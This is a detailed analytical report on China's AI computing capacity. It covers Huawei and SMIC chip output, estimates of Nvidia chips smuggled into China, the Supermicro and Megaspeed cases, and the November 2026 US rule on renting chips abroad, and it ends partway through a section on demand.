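Under the equipment controls, SMIC has to print its finest circuits with repeated exposures on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Every extra exposure takes machine time and can add defects or misalign the pattern, so the factory gets fewer good dies from the same equipment.

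SMIC's transistor density is about half of TSMC's. SMIC can compensate by using more silicon per chip, but larger dies fail more often, and each failure wastes more silicon.

The controls have held back the quality of Chinese factories more than their number. Many plants could still buy DUV machines legally, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House committee. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers. Some factories have since used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and that three plants for Huawei were under construction. Both plans depended on getting enough equipment and improving yields.

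### The dies that came from TSMC

SMIC's record is hard to judge because many Ascend chips contained dies from Taiwan. TSMC made nearly three million of these dies in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. US rules barred Huawei from using TSMC. Blablová and Rahman give a lower figure of more than two million. A later teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies, along with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

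ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one such die, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two. Those chips needed 1.9 million dies, or about 2.4 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Three million TSMC dies would have covered all of them. If TSMC made slightly more than two million, SMIC would have had to supply at most about 400,000.

McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of them. The numbers are consistent with this up to early 2026, but another 430,000 910Cs would need about 1.1 million more dies, bringing the total to 3.5 million. The Ascend 950 will be a better test of SMIC, because Epoch AI expects it to rely much more on SMIC's factories.

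### How other estimates compare

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire presented 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later used it as its central estimate. If that figure is right, the Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of four, probably because Huawei had stockpiled more foreign dies and HBM than officials believed.

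This error hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire estimates Huawei's 2026 compute at under 3 percent of Nvidia's in his median case and 4 to 5 percent in his high case, while Epoch AI's figure is just under 4 percent. Doubling any of these shares would still leave Huawei at no more than 10 percent. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but his high case favours Huawei.

His assumption about imports has proved less accurate. He considered a case in which Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, and concluded that these imports would exceed China's own annual output until at least 2028. The actual number is about a fifth of his three million, even counting every chip waiting in Hong Kong.

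### Huawei's case for larger systems

Huawei accepts that its chips are weaker but argues that the whole system matters more. Zhang Ping'an, who runs its cloud business, describes the approach as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. In August 2025 another executive, Tao Jingwen, said that companies led by Huawei should already be able to "largely overcome" the American restrictions on compute.

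The CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, is the best evidence for this. It can be set against a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, using peak ratings from Huawei and from Blablová and Rahman:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | 72 B200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | 300 | 162 | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Rated power of the chips (kW) | 269 | 72 | 3.7 |

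Huawei's system has almost twice the rated speed, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about twice the energy per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra energy is easier for it to supply than the extra chips. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would be enough for only about 1,100 of these systems.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data for a distant chip may have to wait at a crowded link. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters, because Huawei hasn't published the speeds between distant chips. It advertises a link speed of 2 terabytes per second for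 each chip, but Epoch AI thinks this probably counts both directions, which would mean a chip can send about 1 terabyte per second.

It should matter least for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. An operator can spread these experts over many chips, so that each chip holds fewer of them, and the messages between chips are tiny. By Huawei's own comparison, splitting such models across a CloudMatrix raised output to 2,400 tokens per second per chip, from 600 for a chip outside the system.

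Training on Ascends has gone worse. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia without completing a run. Chinese developers often describe CANN as unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek also found that a 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, although its peak rating is 76 percent of the H100's. If that shortfall applied to all of Huawei's chips, the 880,000 H100e of 2026 would fall to about 700,000, but one test of one chip is weak evidence for that correction.

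The November 2026 rule on rented chips gives Chinese developers fewer alternatives to Huawei's chips, and software can improve quickly when demanding customers use it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* warns that the rule could strengthen Huawei for this reason. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If it succeeds, Huawei will have much better evidence that its systems can train a leading model, though it would still have to make enough of them.

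### Other Chinese designers

Huawei's Chinese competitors have together sold almost as many AI chips as it has, but with far less compute. These are ChinaTalk's estimates, some of which run only to mid-2025:

| Designer | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
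| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

The nine smaller designers have 49 percent of the units but 23 percent of the compute, because their average chip is worth only 0.17 H100e. Unit counts for Chinese chips can therefore be very misleading without the mix of models. Huawei, for example, said in August 2025 that it had 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province with a combined 75.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 318 trillion FLOP/s per card, less than half the speed of a 910C, so most of the cards must have been older models. If the figure is a 16-bit rating, the whole fleet was worth about 77,000 H100e.

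Epoch AI's sales data leave out all nine, so an analyst using them for a national total should add about 200,000 H100e. Not all of these chips come from Chinese factories. TSMC can still make simpler designs with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM for Chinese customers, and the House committee mentions a dispute over how to classify one of Enflame's chips.

More output from these companies won't necessarily raise China's total. They need the same SMIC wafers and CXMT memory as Huawei, and Epoch AI already assumes that a quarter of CXMT's HBM goes to them in 2026. As long as HBM is the scarcest input, each stack Cambricon buys is one Huawei can't use. Chips with other kinds of memory, such as the 950PR, avoid that limit.

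## Estimating how many chips are smuggled into China

Analysts have to estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the part of the trade that becomes public. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), makes two estimates. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and the other with sellers who offer such chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Combined, they give a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

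### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI found twelve cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. The table rounds them to the nearest 10,000.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 140,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 160,000 | 280,000 |

This total could be too high, because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because investigators miss some smuggling. The model corrects for both:

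smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that is discovered. For the other correction, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts about 20 percent for reporting errors. Taking the middle of each range and counting the smaller cases in full leaves about 150,000 of the 280,000 H100e.

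| Detection rate | If every alleged chip reached China | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate nearly reproduces that range, as the last column shows, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate.

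Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion, where the rate is 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is 33 percent. Epoch assumes a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The main text of its report gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. With 60 percent as the upper limit, the lowest figure in the table would be about 250,000.

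The detection rate has to be the share of smuggled compute that investigators find, which can differ greatly from the share of schemes they find. Suppose one smuggler moves 100,000 chips and nine others move 10,000 each. If investigators catch only the largest, they have found 10 percent of the schemes but 53 percent of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice, a detection rate of 25 percent may be too low, which would make the estimated total too high.

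New cases can also lead to double counting. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reported the arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips to China. At $18,000 per H100e, roughly the rate in the Supermicro case, that is about 17,000 H100e. An analyst who adds the case to the list and keeps the detection rate at 25 percent raises the estimated total by about 67,000 H100e. But the model's estimate of undetected chips may already include these, in which case the analyst should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

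### Counting the sellers

The second calculation is

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through such sellers

Journalists can find sellers of smuggled chips because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through these sellers and that some buyers arrange the rest themselves.

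The geometric middles of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips in 2024

The number of chips per seller is the weak input. Raising it from 204 to 12,000 raises the estimated total from 19,000 chips to 1.1 million. Reporters mostly had to rely on what sellers told them, and sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same stock in several shops.

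For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because journalists published fewer counts. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, after the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times had reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, almost $400 million of that from a single seller. The seller-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

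### Why the blend has a narrower range

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the known cases. The resulting median of 660,000 is still closer to the sellers' median of 700,000 than to the cases' 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of high values. For example, the unweighted average of a 1.5 million draw and a 300,000 draw is 900,000, which is above both medians.

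Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. The estimates share some evidence, including five of the smaller cases, and the Financial Times' $1 billion may include some of the Supermicro servers. Treating the estimates as alternatives, either of which might be right, gives a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which is probably a fairer statement of the uncertainty.

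### Comparison with other estimates

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

| Year and source | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 0.76 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 0.94 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 1.44 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 1.71 | 480,000 |

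For 2024, Epoch AI's higher chip count and more powerful mix of chips contribute equally to the gap. CNAS assumed that about two-thirds of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, while Epoch AI put the H100s and H200s at 83 percent. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30 percent more chips and, because it assumes that about half were Blackwells, 19 percent more compute per chip.

ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk rounds CNAS's chip count to 140,000 and treats each chip as a full H100. With CNAS's own mix of chips, the total would be about 415,000 H100e.

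The three estimates overlap widely, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based its method for counting sellers on CNAS's. They also depend on the same few cases. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

All three estimates count chips that reached China, but fewer may be in use. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips and that nobody knows how well other engineers can repair them.

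Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, but extending that trend to 2026 would be a mistake. The H20 restriction and the arrival of Blackwell chips both raised the 2025 figure. Since then, the United States has allowed some H200 sales and disrupted several large smuggling operations, although Beijing's import limits still give Chinese buyers a reason to buy smuggled chips.

### The customs check

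Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate. China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion. If smuggled AI servers accounted for the whole gap, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at $18,000 each, or 27 percent of the median estimate.

Gaps like this are common in trade statistics and can have innocent causes:

- **Route.** Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a distributor in Hong Kong buys a Malaysian-made server and sells it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.
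- **Classification.** One office may file a machine as a server and the other as computer parts.
- **Valuation and timing.** Import values normally include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. Neither could plausibly explain most of a gap this large.

The most serious alternative explanation is trade through Hong Kong, which an analyst can test by counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong together with its exports to China. Some of the servers could also have contained chips that were legal to sell at the time. The price per server helps identify AI servers, which cost many times more than ordinary ones. If the gap was just as large before the 2022 controls, most of it is probably a statistical discrepancy. Even if a gap remains after these checks, it covers only one route.

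### The Supermicro case

US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees, and police have arrested an executive. The indictment alleges that the employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary company, and that brokers moved most of them to China. The only shipments it explicitly traces to China are worth $510 million and date from April and May 2025. Prosecutors infer the rest partly because the intermediary lacked the space to store or use so many servers.

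The $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100e. If no more than that had reached China, the corrected figure in the 25 percent row would fall from 610,000 to about 370,000.

Most of the cases on the list were allegations not yet proven in court when Epoch AI published it in April 2026. By 17 November the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

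### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Between 2023 and November 2025 the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The table of cases lists the difference of 50,000. Those chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or at a site missing from the inventory, or Megaspeed may have sold them legally elsewhere. Excluding them would lower the estimate from 610,000 to about 430,000. If Chinese companies rented them in an unlisted data centre abroad, they would belong in the count of rented chips instead.

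The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The two departments announced no charges when they confirmed the investigation on 17 November 2026. Six days later the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing concerns about diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

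Nvidia says it follows the government's sanctions lists and is cooperating with congressional investigations. It put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given permission.

Internal Megaspeed records, which Reuters reviewed, list $13.3 billion of contracts from 2024 and 2025. That sum is a poor basis for estimating how many chips were smuggled. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) says the records don't show any hardware reaching China. The total also mixes purchases with loans and refundable deposits, so it can count the same equipment more than once. About $300 million of it comes from agreements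 between Megaspeed subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

The case also led to upheaval at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang (no relation). US intelligence agencies reportedly suspect her of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had been compromised (the Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*). The board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. President Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence of him breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). An independent investigation for Nvidia continues, and the board has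 set up a committee to oversee export compliance (BusinessToday's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*).

Four days after his return, Bloomberg reported direct evidence of Blackwell chips in China. Companies at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang had listed Nvidia hardware in loan documents, including a GB300 NVL72 rack that Bloomberg identified by its serial number. The rack's 72 chips come to roughly 180 H100e. Local media say the site is designed to hold up to 800,000 servers, but this doesn't show how many Nvidia chips are there. Bloomberg doesn't know how the rack reached China and found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted it, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. The documents cover only equipment that companies pledged against loans, so they give at best a minimum count for the site.

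## Chinese use of rented chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips that never enter China by renting them in a data centre abroad. This compute appears in neither China's customs records nor the smuggling estimates, and recent figures range from about 450,000 to 1 million H100e. US rules largely allowed such renting until November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 758 H100s.

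### Why renting was lawful

US export rules cover goods, software and technology that someone ships, transmits or hands over. A company that rents a chip sends its code and data over a network and gets the results back, while the chip stays with its owner. BIS had therefore advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user, as WilmerHale points out.

The 2023 rule applied to chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It stopped ByteDance from buying H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but didn't mention renting them from a Malaysian owner. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined lists of the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

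In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS called such training a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges a supplier to ask questions, but it doesn't ban the sale.

### Who rents, and where

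ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese renter of chips abroad. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that it was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He put Malaysia's new data-centre capacity at around 3 gigawatts over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it directly to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and thought Microsoft and Oracle had probably taken some of the rest on ByteDance's behalf. His remarks are almost two years old and rest on an industry analyst's knowledge of the market, so they are better evidence of which companies rent than of how much capacity they rent.

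### Three ways to estimate the amount

If a cloud contract becomes public, an analyst can convert its value into chips:

H100e rented = payment per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100e, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e, or 38,000 at $3. The usual mistake is to treat the value of a multi-year contract as one year's rent. At $2 an hour, a five-year deal worth $10 billion pays for about 114,000 H100e, but this mistake gives 570,000.

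Data-centre capacity gives a second estimate. If a third of Malaysia's 3,000 megawatts powers AI chips and Chinese companies rent half of that, they rent 500 megawatts. That would support 340,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 600,000 if they were B200s. Both fractions are guesses, and the result is proportional to each.

Analysts can also add up the compute reported for individual tenants. They will find the large, well-known deals this way but miss those that go through intermediaries. They may also count the same chips twice, because one report may describe a building that Oracle leases in Malaysia and another may describe the chips that ByteDance rents inside it.

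### The estimates on one base

ChinaTalk's estimate for April 2026 is 2.8 million H100e. Legal purchases, Chinese-designed chips and smuggled chips make up about 1.8 million of that, which leaves roughly 1 million, or about 36%, rented. Its November estimate of the rented share is much lower, at about a fifth.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips will make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Cassia King calculated in May 2026 that even a modest share of US cloud capacity would increase China's compute by more than 60 percent.

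Some of these figures are shares of a total that includes the rented chips, while King's is the increase that rented chips add to the rest. A share *s* of the total adds *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) to the rest, so rented chips that make up a quarter of the total add a third to the rest. The table applies each figure to the same 1.8 million H100e of compute that China doesn't rent.

| Estimate | Rented share of total | Boost to other compute | Rented H100e |
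|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 20% | 25% | 450,000 |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 25% | 33% | 600,000 |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 33% | 50% | 900,000 |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 35% | 54% | 980,000 |
| King, May 2026 | More than 38% | More than 60% | About 1.1 million or more |

King's figure doesn't conflict with the others, because it is for what China could gain, not what it already rents. It is also plausible, since 1.1 million H100e would be 8 percent of the about 14 million that the five American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

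Growth in China's other compute can't explain the conflict between ChinaTalk's two figures. If Chinese companies still rented 980,000 H100e in November, that would be one-fifth of the total only if China had 3.9 million H100e of other compute, more than twice the April figure. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is less than 0.9 million H100e. ChinaTalk must therefore have cut its estimate of the rented chips, probably by about a third to a half. The Institute for Progress's figure for the end of 2026 lies between ChinaTalk's two figures.

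If China's other compute grew by half in 2027, from 1.8 million to 2.7 million H100e, rented compute would have to more than double, from 600,000 to 1.35 million, to match the institute's figure for that year. Most of that increase would now need American licences, unless the chips were in the United States.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving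 Jensen Huang.

The legal text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI" because of an executive order. Under its main provision, section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP ratings.

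BIS reviews these applications case by case. Sales to Chinese companies abroad still face a presumption of denial, so the rule treats renting more leniently than owning.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Including their share of the servers and network, 758 H100s use about 1.1 megawatts. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

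Newer chips reach the limit sooner. A data centre can rent out 222 Nvidia B300s before it needs a licence, and together they provide only about 560 H100e. The B300 uses up more of the limit because its TPP reflects its very high 4-bit speed.

At 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, 758 H100s training at 16 bits would perform

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

or about half a percent of Grok 4's total. DeepSeek used 2.7 times as many chips to train V3. But the limit applies to the chips a tenant can use at one time, and not to the operations they perform. A tenant who kept the same chips busy for a year could reach almost 10^25 FLOP.

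### Checking customers and their customers

A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who the tenants are. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

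The same duty extends to the customers' own customers. If a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand to train a model for Alibaba, the compute counts as provided "for" a Chinese company, even though the start-up isn't Chinese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that providing models to a Chinese company can count too, so operators may have to rewrite contracts that don't let them see what a tenant does with the chips.

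Operators are also responsible for how chips are used after delivery. If a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 800 of them to ByteDance, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips stay in the same place. The rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites are "linked". BIS defines linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites of 500 H100s each would together exceed the limit if they worked this way for a Chinese tenant.

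Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. Operators that miss it and continue the service may face export restrictions. BIS doesn't define "significant volume" in this provision, though the term seems to mean the same 12 million TPP.

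### The older control and the 50 percent test

BIS also claims that some of this renting was never lawful. BIS says that since 2023, exporting chips "for an entity" in China has included sending them to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on computing services.

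The older test depends on a share of the data centre and the new one on an absolute amount, so they can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 (60%) | Licence | Free |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | Free | Free |
| 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | Free | Licence |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | Licence | Licence |

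### Five countries and the UAE

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Exports to about 40 countries already required such a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it sent, how many, and to whom. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. Either company needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

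BIS will consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department can add other countries to the list. It also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the US export system for governments that tolerate evasion.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement in the rule for chips sent to the UAE, with an exception when every party is on a preapproved list. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention the UAE. The country probably gets separate treatment because the United States moved it into A:5, a group of trusted export partners, in July 2026. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that it was the first Arab country to get this status. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026)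 wrote that it was unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls. The November rule partly reverses that relaxation, at least for companies not on the list.

### Foundries and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad, because it gives contract factories fewer ways to set aside the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The change applies to designers with a location or parent in China, another country in the restricted groups or one of the five newly listed countries. BIS generally has to approve or authorise these designers first. This could affect the smaller Chinese companies that still rely on TSMC for simpler chips.

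Factories and packaging companies also need a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't already approved.

The rule deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its licence exception for small orders and its control on the weights of closed models. It keeps the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule. BIS can therefore still control a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Brazil, and section 744.24 depends on that jurisdiction.

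### What the rule leaves open

The limit is often described as 12 million TPP per Chinese customer, but the text uses the plural "companies". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the wording doesn't make clear whether an operator must add separate customers together. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to Alibaba and 500 to Tencent provides 7.9 million TPP to each and 15.8 million in total, so its operator would need a licence only if the two customers are added together.

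A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 7,000 without any operator exceeding the limit. It could serve users from all ten sites, but a large training run would need fast connections between them, and the sites might then count as linked. Some renting for inference could therefore continue without licences even if BIS refuses every application for a large cluster.

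Data centres inside the United States are a bigger gap. Chips installed there have not been exported, so *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the rule doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent them. King's estimate of the potential boost from US cloud capacity therefore still matters, to the extent that this capacity is in the United States.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing which video to show next. A data centre can provide any amount of compute for such a system if the supplier reports it to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest content, not generate it. But the same chips can also train a language model, so BIS would need to know what the tenant runs on them. Analysts need to know this too, because any chips that ByteDance rents only for recommendations count towards its rented compute, but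 the rule won't take them away.

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because the agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but they must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the limit and on how operators must add up linked sites. President Trump has spoken of restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, though it isn't clear what he has in mind.

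The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government publishes those figures, analysts can use them to replace at least one guess in the capacity method, the share of Malaysia's data centres that runs AI chips, but they will still need to know who the tenants are.

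## Measuring demand for compute

Demand for compute is the amount companies would buy or rent at a given price. Their purchases show this amount if they can buy freely. When export controls hold supply below demand, companies buy all they can get, so their purchases are the same whether they wanted twice as much or ten times as much. An analyst of China therefore has to look for other signs of demand, such as what companies spend, what they pay per chip, how many tokens their models process, and whether they turn customers away.

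Grey-market prices give the most direct estimate. If buyers pay more than the normal price,

demand at the normal price = chips bought × (price paid ÷ normal price)^e

where *e*, the elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1 percent. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100,000 chips at three times the normal price, which is about how much H200 servers have risen on the mainland in a year. At the normal price they would have bought about 170,000 if *e* is 0.5, and 300,000 if it is 1. Analysts have to guess *e*. They should also take today's price outside China as the normal one, because memory has become more expensive everywhere.

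### Capital spending

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion in 2026, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). It expects the six largest US cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion, about five times as much. The latest quarterly accounts that Moody's compares show a similar gap:

| Company | Capital spending, April to June 2026 ($ billion) |
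|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 44.9 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 |
| Meta | 31.1 |
| Alibaba | 10.0 |
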